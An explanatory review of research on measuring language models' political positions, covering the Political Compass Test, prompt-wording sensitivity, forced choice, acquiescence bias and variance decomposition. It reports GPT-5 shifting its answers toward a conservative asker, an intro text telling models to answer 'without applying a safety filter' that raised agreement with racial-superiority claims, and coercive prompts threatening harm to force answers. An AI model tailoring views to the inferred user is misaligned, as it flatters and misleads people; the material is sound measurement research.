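# Are the Political Positions of Language Models Measurable Properties or Artefacts of Prompting?

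## What would count as a language model's own political position?

Large language models are programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on very large collections of text. Companies train them further to work as assistants, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have given these models political questionnaires, much as pollsters do with people, and the models usually score left of centre. But the same questions can produce very different scores when the context around them changes, so researchers disagree about whether the score reflects the model or the way the questions were asked.

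In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test (PCT) to OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored the answers from -2 (left) to +2 (right). GPT-5 averaged about -1.07 when it had no information about the asker, and +0.47 when a single sentence before each proposition introduced the asker as a conservative Republican. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also moved right but stayed left of centre, going from -1.12 to -0.50. One could call GPT-5 a left-leaning model that humours conservatives, or a model with no position at all. Both descriptions fit these results, because "position" can mean several things, and GPT-5 has one in some senses but not in others.

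### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The starting text is the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt often begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a person with a stated outlook, such as a Democrat. A model's default position is the score it gets when the prompt includes no persona and no information about who is asking.

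A model's answer to a multiple-choice question is a spread of probability over the options. If a model puts 70% on "disagree" and 30% on "agree", repeated runs of the same prompt will fairly often give contradictory answers. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by sampling many answers or, where the developer allows it, read them directly.

A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and meet its developer's norms. Both kinds of model turn a prompt into probabilities by computing intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can record and change these activations in open models.

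### The questionnaires

The Political Compass, the website that hosts the PCT, dates from 2001. Its makers thought a single left-right line was adequate for economics but misleading for social attitudes. Their example is France's National Front, which people call far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialist Party's. The test therefore gives two coordinates, each from -10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

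In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) break down the Political Compass Test by topic. They count 14 propositions on the economy, 18 on personal social values and 12 on wider society, with the rest on one's country and the world, religion and sex. A typical proposition is "the freer the market, the freer the people". The options are strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. Without a neutral option, an undecided person or a model whose training discourages it from taking sides has no valid answer.

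The site does not publish its scoring formula, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recovered it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 randomly filled answer sheets and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. Eighteen propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item and 0.47 for a social one. A respondent who answered at random would average zero on both axes. The paper's reported variances imply a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one, so a single economic score of -2 is only one standard deviation from the random average.

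This also makes the centre of the compass hard to interpret. A model may land there because its answers are moderate, or because they have little to do with the content of the questions. The centre does not represent the average opinion of any public either. Debevc and colleagues note that the propositions have hardly changed since 2001, although the issues that divide people have, and that mainstream opinion differs from country to country.

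However, a habit of answering without regard to content doesn't always produce a centrist score. Törnberg and Schimmel classed 36 propositions as right-wing to agree with and only 20 as left-wing, so a respondent who ticked plain "agree" throughout would score about +0.26 on their scale. A habit of agreeing should therefore push models to the right, so it is a poor explanation of their left-leaning scores.

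Unlike the PCT, surveys from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, come with answers from a known population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes a standing panel of roughly 10,000 US adults whom Pew recruits at random and surveys online or by telephone. A researcher can put a panel question to a model and compare the distribution of its answers with that of a group such as Republicans. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. This measure takes the order of the options into account, so if everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" counts as closer to them than one that answers "not at all".

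Pew also publishes a political typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups by their values. Pew's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* says that the 2021 edition used 27 questions and that choices made in building the typology can change the groups dramatically. The current edition uses 30 questions and a November 2025 survey of 10,357 adults, according to Pew's *About the Political Typology*. An online quiz assigns visitors to the group whose typical answers are closest to their own. Törnberg and Schimmel instead scored 25 of the quiz items on a left-right scale, which makes models easy to compare but discards the finer distinctions that Pew built the typology to capture.

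### The early findings

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release. They used the PCT and two tools that help German and Dutch voters find the party nearest to their views. On the 38 German statements, ChatGPT matched the Greens best (72.4%) and the nationalists worst (38.2%). They then ran five repeats, one with no changes and the others with the statements reversed in order, altered in formality, negated or translated. The Greens came first or joint first every time. The paper's total of 630 statements includes these repeats. There were 130 distinct statements, 100 of which were used in all six runs. On the PCT, the direction of ChatGPT's position was more stable than its distance from the centre. It stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout, but Röttger and colleagues point out that it came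 out much nearer the centre when the propositions were negated.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 questions from Pew's panel and read nine models' answers from their next-token probabilities. They rated each model's similarity to groups of Americans on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally similar to conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774). text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, scored 0.683 for conservatives and 0.721 for liberals.

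In these figures, the tuned model is less similar than the base model to both liberals and conservatives. Its similarity to liberals fell less, and people often cite this result as a shift towards liberals. Similarity to liberals fell partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas real liberals disagree with one another.

### Reliability and construct validity

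Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed a similar problem in psychological testing. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they treated every test score as reflecting both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. They defined reliability as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods as different as possible. Giving a model the PCT twice, or in two close paraphrases, checks reliability. Comparing its PCT score with the essays it writes on the same issues comes closer to checking validity. A model that always picked the first option would get the same score every time, so the score would be reliable, but it would have nothing to do with politics.

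Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, when that thing cannot be observed directly. The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Research on language models has been slow to adopt this concept. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. Where developers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested.

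Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend defining a concept before choosing how to measure it. A researcher starts from a loose "background concept" (ideology is one of their examples) and narrows it to an explicit statement of what to measure. Otherwise, researchers can mistake a disagreement about what a word means for a disagreement about data. They can narrow "the model has a political position" in at least four ways.

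### Four meanings of "position"

Let s(c) be the model's expected score on a fixed set of questions in context c, where c is everything else in the prompt, including the wording around the questions, the language, the answer format, and any hint about who is asking.

Under the strictest definition, a model has its own political position only if its score s(c) is nearly the same in every context c. To support that claim, researchers would need to search widely for contexts that change the score and find none. One reproducible counterexample is enough to refute it, as GPT-5's swing of 1.54 points does for that model. A weaker definition requires only that the model stay on one side of the centre. GPT-4o did so in the one comparison above, but a single comparison is limited evidence that it would do so in other contexts.

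A position might instead be an average of s(c) over a stated range of prompts. Debevc and colleagues work this way, sampling 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions, answer format and other prompt features for each model. This approach needs enough samples and a defence of the range, because the average depends on which prompts are included. For example, if GPT-5's users were a mixture of unidentified users and declared conservative Republicans, the two scores above imply that its average would be left of centre if conservatives made up half of the users and almost exactly zero if they made up 70%. Röttger and colleagues urge researchers to make "local rather than global claims" about models' values, and stating the range is one way to do so.

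A moderate average can also hide a mix of liberal and conservative views that few people would call centrist in a person. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that xAI's model Grok had a moderate overall lean in political conversations because its conservative answers on security and national strength offset its liberal ones on social justice.

Törnberg and Schimmel prefer the term "response profile", which means the whole function s rather than any single value of it. GPT-5 leans left for an unidentified asker and right for a conservative one, and on this view that pattern is a fact about the model. For the profile to be more than a list of past results, the evidence has to show that it is regular enough for a researcher to predict the model's responses in new contexts, such as a prompt that describes the conservative asker in different words.

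In the last sense, a model's political position is a structure in its activations that causes its answers. This fits the account of psychological measurement in *The concept of validity*, where Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Finding a pattern of activations that correlates with left-wing answers is not enough, since the network may carry information that does not affect its output. A researcher has to change the pattern while holding the prompt fixed, and find that the political answers change as predicted while unrelated answers do not. Even then, the pattern might represent the asker's politics, in which case it would cause the answers without being the model's own position in any ordinary sense. Checking whether the pattern stays the same from one asker to another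 would help to distinguish these possibilities.

If a model's answers are fixed, its average answer is the same over any range of prompts and its profile is flat. But a model can have an average answer and a perfectly regular profile without having a fixed answer to any question.

None of the four meanings requires the model to believe anything. A party manifesto holds no beliefs, but every reader finds the same answers in it, so it has a position in the strictest behavioural sense. The meaning that concerns activations is a claim about mechanism, which researchers can test without settling whether networks have minds. Similarly, Santurkar and colleagues write of models' "opinions" for brevity, but add that they do not regard models as having opinions of their own.

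### Knowing an ideology and favouring it

A language model can know an ideology without favouring it, just as a historian of fascism may know the doctrine in detail and reject all of it. Here, a model knows an ideology if it can reproduce the ideology's views and apply them to new questions on request, and favours it if it produces those views when the prompt has not called for them.

A model's default political position and its ability to adopt other positions can vary separately. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found that both models defaulted to the libertarian left. GPT-4 could still take on assigned political roles that conflicted with that default, while GPT-3.5 had trouble telling libertarian roles from authoritarian ones. So a model's skill at playing a conservative is not evidence that its default lean is weak.

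A model's failure to adopt a persona is harder to interpret. When Debevc and colleagues gave political personas to models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, the larger models distinguished the personas more clearly. But most of the models did not move in the intended direction on the social axis when given the authoritarian-left persona. They may have understood that outlook poorly, or the prompt may not have overcome their default lean. Either could produce the same coordinates. One recent proposal, ideological depth, combines a model's readiness to follow political instructions with the richness of its internal political features, but both seem closer to knowledge of political views than to a preference among them. GPT-5's answers to the conservative Republican similarly show that the model can identify the options a conservative would choose, but not whether it favours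 any of them.

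## How much do answers change with wording, option order and answer format?

The mildest test of whether a model meets the strictest definition above is to make a change that should not matter, such as replacing a word in the instructions with a synonym or reordering the options. Models often give different answers after such changes, and some researchers conclude that the models' political scores are artefacts of prompting. Others reply that the changes mostly affect individual answers and barely move a model's overall placement.

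### The case that scores are artefacts

Röttger and colleagues made the best-known version of this case in 2024, using models that are now old. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the PCT to a language model. Ten of these used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four options, and only three tested robustness other than by repeating the same prompt.

They then gave ten models the propositions and the options without telling them to pick one. Four of the ten never chose an option, including three of the four GPT models, and the fourth GPT model chose one only once. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so only 75.8% of the time. Two of the researchers read 100 of the replies that made no choice. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them and for one side in 22, and it refused to answer in only 6.

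Models responded differently to added instructions that pressed them to answer. These ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the researcher would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 hardly ever complied with any of them, while GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 80.6% of the time. Meta's Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with those that included threats. For many of these models, then, researchers could get a PCT score only by adding an instruction that the test does not contain.

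Röttger and colleagues then tried ten wordings of the opening question on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its coordinates went from (-1.5, -1.9) to (-3.2, -4.4), with the economic score first. Mistral's moved from (-3.6, -5.2) to (-6.0, -3.5). Each move is about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. However, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

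The last experiment replaced the options with writing tasks, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance on the proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most multiple-choice wordings and disagreed under most open-ended ones. No proposition went the other way. Röttger and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards right-leaning and libertarian answers. For GPT-3.5, 66.6% of the changes on economic questions were to the right, and 84.6% of those on social questions were libertarian. But if every reversal runs from agreement to disagreement, its political direction depends only on which propositions the model agreed with in the first place. A habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements, or of disagreeing in essays, could produce the same figures without any change of ideology. (Whether such writing tasks resemble what users ask for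 is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

### Larger models are more consistent, up to a point

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, took 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. For each one they wrote three paraphrases, a negation, and an opposite that avoids words like "not". They put the statements to six models using six instructions, each with the answer labels in both orders, and drew 30 answers per prompt to distinguish consistent answers from random ones.

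They also had six students answer a sample of 50 statements and their variants. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of answers always match and 0 when they match no more often than they would by chance. A perfectly consistent respondent would score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to -1 on negations and opposites. Model sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

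| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | -0.11 | -0.17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | -0.36 | -0.23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | -0.36 | -0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | -0.30 | -0.25 |
| Students | 0.90 | -0.69 | -0.65 |

The three Llama 2 models belong to the same family, so they give a cleaner comparison of sizes than models from different companies would. Consistency under paraphrase rises steadily with size, and the largest model matches the students. Consistency under negation doesn't improve between 13B and 70B, and remains about half the students' level. The negation result matters because a model that answered "agree" to everything would pass any paraphrase test, and only negations and opposites would reveal the problem.

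Ceron and colleagues then looked for a political lean using only the statements on which a model had passed every test. The models sided more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones, although the larger models also favoured law-and-order policies. Ceron and colleagues conclude that a left lean is a reliable finding only for models of at least 20B parameters, among which they include GPT-3.5. Their tests seem a reasonable way to find out which of a model's answers are stable, but we can learn little from them about an ordinary questionnaire score, which includes the unstable answers too.

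### Newer models

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, most of them international disputes, using three wordings of each direct question. Every model reversed its position at least once. By a count from the paper's results table, reversals occurred in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Mistral 7B accounted for 11 of these, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 for one each.

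Some of these reversals may be due to chance rather than wording, because the researchers collected one reply per wording, at a setting that encourages varied output. Ceron and colleagues drew 30 samples for each prompt, which guards against this problem.

Alali and colleagues also tried stronger interventions, taking the majority answer across three wordings each time. Reversing the framing of the question (for instance, asking whether Russia was "unjustified" rather than "justified") changed the model's stance in 27 of the 216 combinations. Adding a short argument for the other side changed it in 45, but an argument gives the model new information, so changing its answer isn't necessarily inconsistent. In 118 combinations, the majority stance survived every intervention, including a change of language where the researchers tried one. No intervention changed any model's stance on whether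 Palestinians are oppressed or whether the blockade of Qatar was justified.

Politically loaded words are a harder case because they change a question's tone and arguably some of its meaning. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of questions that differed only in terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In seven models with publicly available parameters, changing the term reversed the side the model took in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open-ended ones. In three closed commercial models, the figures were 7.3% and 1.2%. Recent commercial models differed widely, though, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversing in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in at most 0.9%. Answer format also mattered. In the seven open models, matched multiple-choice and open-ended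 answers fell on the same side of the issue only 70.6% of the time.

The evidence on option order is mixed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, in a model with only 3.5B parameters. In *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings, models' scores under the normal and reversed orders correlated at 0.93 for multiple-choice answers and 0.73 for open-ended ones. A high correlation means the models keep roughly the same ranking, but many of their individual answers could still have changed.

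### Decoding settings against wording

Decoding settings, which control how software picks a model's next token, are another possible source of unstable scores. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) varied three of them: temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens; top-k, which limits the choice to the k most likely tokens; and the number of beams, which is how many candidate continuations the software compares. Two values for each setting and the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues gave 80 combinations for each of four small open models.

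Temperature and top-k had no detectable effect on Political Compass Test (PCT) scores. Wording had a statistically significant effect on the economic score of all four models, but on the social score of only one, Google's Gemma. The effect of the number of beams is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Its tables show a strong effect on both of Falcon's PCT scores and on Llama 3's social score. On 8 Values, a similar quiz, no decoding setting mattered according to the paper's text, but its table shows that the number of beams had a large effect on all four of Falcon's scores.

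These tests also don't measure how large the effect of wording is. If decoding settings hardly matter, the eight runs of each wording are nearly identical, so even a small difference between wordings will look highly significant. Measuring the size of the effect requires splitting the variance into parts, which is the subject of the next section.

Kamal and colleagues found that training models on non-political data can also shift their PCT scores, which makes it harder to read the test as a measure of politics. They trained the same models further on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, such as film reviews and mathematics problems. The social score shifted significantly in 15 of 16 cases with the non-political data and in 13 of 16 with the political data. The economic score shifted significantly in 11 of 16 cases with each. One possible explanation is that any further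 training changes how a model handles multiple-choice questions, which in turn changes its score.

### Why an average can stay put while answers flip

The main evidence that models have measurable political positions comes from parliamentary motions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They used the parties' votes to fit a formula that predicts where experts place each party, then applied it to the models' votes. This placed the models in the centre or on the centre-left.

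The models also voted on the Dutch and Norwegian motions under five variations of the prompt. One added detail, three replaced "for" and "against" with other labels such as "support" and "oppose", and one reversed the order of the labels. Small models such as Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Llama 2 7B changed their votes most often, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. But the estimated positions and the rates of agreement with each party hardly changed for any model.

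Suppose, for example, that a questionnaire has 100 items, each scored -1 for a left-wing answer and +1 for a right-wing one. Suppose also that a model has a 70% chance of giving the left-wing answer to each item, whatever the wording and independently of its other answers. Two wordings will then produce different answers on about 42 items (100 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but the average score under each wording will be close to -0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Comparing single answers would therefore make the model look erratic, even though its average is reliably left-wing.

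The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of items. For the same model, it would be about 0.22 on the 18 propositions that determine the PCT's economic score and 0.02 on the 2,701 Dutch motions. So the PCT coordinates may vary more than the parliamentary placements partly because the PCT has fewer items.

The example assumes that errors on different items are independent, which is often false. Rewording the opening question changes the prompt for every item at once. If "state your opinion" makes a model more assertive than "how do you perceive", many answers will shift together, and adding more items won't average out the shift. The remedy is to average over many wordings as well.

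### Errors that every prompt shares

Even that remedy has a limit. One can write an average score as

average score = p + b + e,

where p is the position the researcher wants to measure, b is an error common to every prompt, and e is whatever varies from item to item and from wording to wording. More items and more wordings push e towards zero, but they leave b exactly where it was. A score with a large b can therefore be reliable without being valid.

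The forced choice is the obvious candidate for b. A model might have firm answers to 40 of 100 items, 20 on each side, and give balanced replies to the other 60 if allowed. When forced to choose, it might pick the left-wing option on 45 of those 60 and the right-wing option on 15. Its firm answers alone would average zero, but its score across all 100 items would be (35 - 65)/100 = -0.30. Paraphrasing the items would not change that score if every version still forced a choice.

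Something like this may happen in practice. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model gave balanced, multi-perspective responses to all 84 open-ended political prompts. It argues that the left-leaning scores in other studies may reflect models' defaults when the format rules out balance. However, removing the forced choice does not settle what p is. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that developers usually train assistants to appear neutral when asked directly. A test that accepts those replies will therefore find neutrality even if the model would take a side in a longer exchange, which biases the measurement towards the centre.

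Answer labels can bias the answers to many questions in the same direction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared questions with neutral labels, A and B, to the same questions in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Paraphrasing the questions would not remove this bias if every paraphrase kept the yes/no form.

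A tendency to give one answer can look like a political position. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) had models vote on 48 Swiss referenda. xAI's Grok 4.20 voted No on 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive choice and on 94% of those where Yes was the conservative choice. Mistral Large's figures were 78% and 88%. When a model votes this way, its agreement with a party depends largely on how often that party recommends No. The parliamentary benchmark could have the same problem, because a model that supported nearly every motion would also keep its position when the motions were reworded. Chen and colleagues found that models with a strong tendency towards one vote were less likely to change that vote.

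Researchers can design a test to cancel an error of this kind once they know about it. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, put 89 statements to 11 models in 30 versions each, including versions with the opposite political meaning. For left-wing statements they took the share of answers that agreed minus the share that disagreed, did the same for right-wing statements, and computed

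score = (right-wing result - left-wing result) / 2.

A model that agreed with everything would get 1 on both sides and score zero. Neutral replies counted in the total, but as neither agreement nor disagreement, and nine of the ten instructions allowed free text. Instruction-tuned models still leaned left on this measure, which is evidence that neither a habit of agreeing nor the forced choice explains all of the lean. But the size of the lean varied considerably with the prompt, and for GPT-3.5 it was smaller on items from the World Values Survey, an established academic questionnaire, than on the PCT. Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of the replies because their software could not classify them with confidence. If hedged replies were harder to classify, the remaining ones would overstate how often the models took a side.

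## How can the model's share of the variation be separated from the prompt's?

Averaging over many prompts gives a steadier score, but it hides how far the score moved from one prompt to the next, and why. To recover that information, statisticians split the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) into parts with different causes. Let C be a model's coordinate on one axis of the Political Compass Test (PCT), and let s be a prompt drawn at random from a stated range. The law of total variance is then

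Var[C] = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]).

The first term is the variance of the model's scores when it is given the same prompt many times, averaged over all the prompts. Debevc and colleagues call this response entropy, though it is a variance and not an entropy in the information-theoretic sense. The second term, prompt sensitivity, is the variance of the model's expected score from one prompt to another.

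Suppose a test has a single item, scored -1 for the left-wing answer and +1 for the right-wing one. One model has a 70% chance of answering left under every wording. Another always answers left under 70% of the wordings and right under the rest. If we pick a wording at random and ask once, the score has a mean of -0.4 and a variance of 0.84 for both models. But the variance is all response entropy in the first model and all prompt sensitivity in the second. To tell them apart, we have to ask the same wording repeatedly or read the answer probabilities directly.

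The model's position, in the sense of an average over prompts, is the mean rather than either term. Neither term measures how much models differ from one another, so researchers have to put the same prompts to several models to find that out.

### Two models and four prompts

Here are the expected scores of two imaginary models under four prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean |
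|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | -3 | -1 | -2 | -2 | -2 |
| Model B | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall mean is -1 and the total variance of the eight scores is 1.5. Each model's mean lies one point from the overall mean, so differences between models account for a variance of 1. The prompt means are -2, 0, -1 and -1, so differences between prompts account for a variance of 0.5. These two variances add up to the total because each prompt moves both models by the same amount.

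If B's scores are instead 1, -1, 0 and 0, its mean is still 0, the total variance is still 1.5, and the models still account for 1 of that. But all four prompt means are now -1, so the prompts have no effect of their own. The remaining 0.5 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of a prompt depends on which model receives it. B was two points to the right of A under every prompt in the original version, but it is now four points to the right under prompt 1 and level with A under prompt 2.

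A researcher who only wants to compare A with B could therefore use any single prompt in the original version, but would need several in the altered one. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, turns this into a formula. When a study averages over n prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / n).

In the altered version, this gives 0.67 for one prompt and 0.89 for four. The denominator must also include the variance between prompts if the claim is that a model is left of centre, rather than left of another model, because a prompt that pushes every model to the right can give a left-leaning model a score to the right of zero.

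*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applies the same theory to what models say they prefer for themselves. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing human oversight, in five different ways, but only five models gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 12.4% was stable across the ways of asking and 87.6% was interaction with them. With five ways of asking and five repeats of each, the reliability was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the ways of asking would raise it to 0.516. Hung's methods differ far more than paraphrases do (one asks for a choice, another for an exchange rate), so the percentages don't carry over to political questionnaires. But adding repeats probably helps less than adding prompts there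 too, because repeating a prompt can't average out an interaction with that prompt.

These estimates are also limited by the sample of models and prompts. In an example with simulated data, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses three models and estimates the variance between models at 0.077, with a confidence interval of 0.020 to 4.136.

### Three hundred prompts per condition

Debevc and colleagues applied the law of total variance to the PCT. They tested eight instruction-tuned models, four from Gemma 3 (1B to 27B parameters) and four from Qwen 3 (4B to 32B), each at three levels of numerical precision. The six conditions were no persona, one persona for each quarter of the compass, and a centrist persona. For every combination of model, precision and condition, they drew 300 prompts and applied each to all 62 propositions.

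The prompts varied in language (14 in total), introductory text, the wording and placement of the instructions, and the labels and order of the options. Persona prompts also varied in length and wording. That makes 134,400 possible combinations, so the researchers chose the 300 prompts with a sampling method that spreads them across the values of each feature. Each language, for example, appears in about 21 prompts. This is enough to estimate the average effect of each feature but not most interactions, so if a certain instruction only matters in Polish, that effect becomes part of the unexplained variation.

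In the main experiment, they read the probability of each of the four option labels instead of sampling answers, and put these probabilities into the scoring formula they had recovered from the website. The formula is accurate to about 0.003 points on answer sheets held back for testing. Because it is linear, a model's expected coordinate is the sum of each option's weight times its probability. Response entropy can be calculated from the same probabilities.

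The researchers rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1, which discards everything else the model might have said. A model that would have given a balanced reply 95% of the time therefore gets a score based on the other 5%. All 300 prompts force this choice, so they share this source of error.

Debevc and colleagues express each feature's effect as a standard deviation in compass points. Language had one of the largest effects, often 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instructions, the option labels, the option order and the persona's wording also moved the scores, while numerical precision mattered least. Nearly all of these effects were statistically significant in every model above 1B, but the researchers rightly put little weight on this, because with 5,400 prompts per model even a trivial effect would be significant. The 12B Gemma model's average economic score without a persona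 was -2.73, so a typical change of language would not move it across the centre, but could easily move a model at -0.5 across.

Changing the procedure itself produced larger shifts. In an English-only experiment, models wrote a free answer first and then chose the option that matched it. Without explicit reasoning, this moved scores by -0.65 on the economic axis and -0.72 on the social axis, although the uncertainty intervals that allow for differences between models included zero. With reasoning turned on, the shifts were -1.91 and -1.54. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures, so these estimates are rough. In a denser comparison within the Qwen family, reasoning reduced the scatter across prompts, with the median standard deviation on the social axis falling by 44%. But it also moved the average economic score 0.33 points to the left, so a procedure that gives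 steadier scores may also change the position being measured.

One of the introductory texts told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the free-answer experiment, this text moved social scores in the authoritarian direction for all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement rose for a proposition on racial superiority, but it rose almost as much for one on astrology, which suggests that the text made models more likely to agree in general. The text probably also changes the question. If it does, some of what the study counts as prompt sensitivity is a reasonable response to a different request.

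### How random answers end up in the centre

Random answers to the PCT average to zero because every proposition has two options on each side and their weights cancel. But always picking the first option, with the options in their standard order, puts a respondent at about (0, +4.36), well into the authoritarian half of the compass.

The economic score stays at zero because agreement counts as right-wing on nine of the economic propositions and as left-wing on the other nine. The 43 social propositions split 12 to 31, which leaves a surplus of 19 in one direction. An extreme answer moves the social score by about 0.235 points, so a surplus of 19 should move it by roughly 4.5, close to the actual figure. The imbalance causes this shift, since any number of balanced items would cancel out. Debevc and colleagues instead attribute it to the number of social items.

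To remove this kind of error, they used four versions of the options: the original, one with the labels reversed, one with the answers reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that always picks the first option, or always picks the label A, will choose "strongly agree" as often as "strongly disagree", so its average will be at the centre.

This doesn't help with a model that agrees with every statement wherever the "agree" option appears. Such a model could still score more than four points from the centre on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues acknowledge this, but elsewhere they make the overly strong claim that a model away from the centre must be responding to the propositions consistently.

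The design also creates the opposite problem, since a model that ignores the questions can now look like a centrist. To check for this, the researchers took the most likely answer to each proposition and calculated the share that pointed in a given political direction, which would be 50% by chance. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both axes in every condition, whichever persona it had. Without a persona, nearly four in five of its answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". These emphatic answers cancelled each other out, which put the model in the centre without making it a moderate.

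Larger models were more consistent. Without a persona, the share of economic answers that pointed left rose with size from 50% to 71% in the Gemma family and from 55% to 67% in the Qwen family. The share of libertarian answers on the social axis rose similarly. This is good evidence that the larger models' left-libertarian lean depends at least partly on the content of the questions. The lean is only partial, however, since about three in ten of their answers still point the other way.

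A centrist persona produced more genuine moderation. It mostly softened the largest Gemma model's answers on economic questions without changing their direction. The share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

Other measures can also wrongly make a model look centrist. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) describes a model that assigns 51% to the wrong answer for every person whose views it predicts. Its predictions are nearly useless, but its average answer is close to 50%. If the public is evenly split, the model will appear to have almost no bias.

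A score far from the centre is harder to attribute to random answering or constant agreement. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at (-8.38, -8.10). That is more than four standard deviations from the expected result of random answering on the economic axis and more than six on the social axis, and constant agreement would have left the economic score near zero. But the distance is partly due to the scoring. The study counted only the model's top answer to each proposition, so a 55% preference had the same effect as certainty. Debevc and colleagues weight every option by its probability, which moves the scores of less certain models towards the centre, so the two sets of coordinates aren't directly comparable.

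### Temperature moves variation from one term to the other

Many studies set the temperature to zero so that the model always gives its most likely answer. Repeated runs then agree, and the score looks more reliable. Debevc and colleagues recomputed their results for the four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The total variation stayed roughly flat, but at lower temperatures more of it was prompt sensitivity and less was response entropy.

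For example, suppose a model has a 52% chance of answering left on an item under one wording and a 48% chance under another. If left is scored as -1 and right as +1, the total variance is 1 at a temperature of either 1 or 0. At a temperature of 1, the expected score moves only from -0.04 to +0.04 between wordings, so almost all of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers to the same wording. At a temperature of 0, the model always answers left under the first wording and right under the second, so all of the variance comes from the wording.

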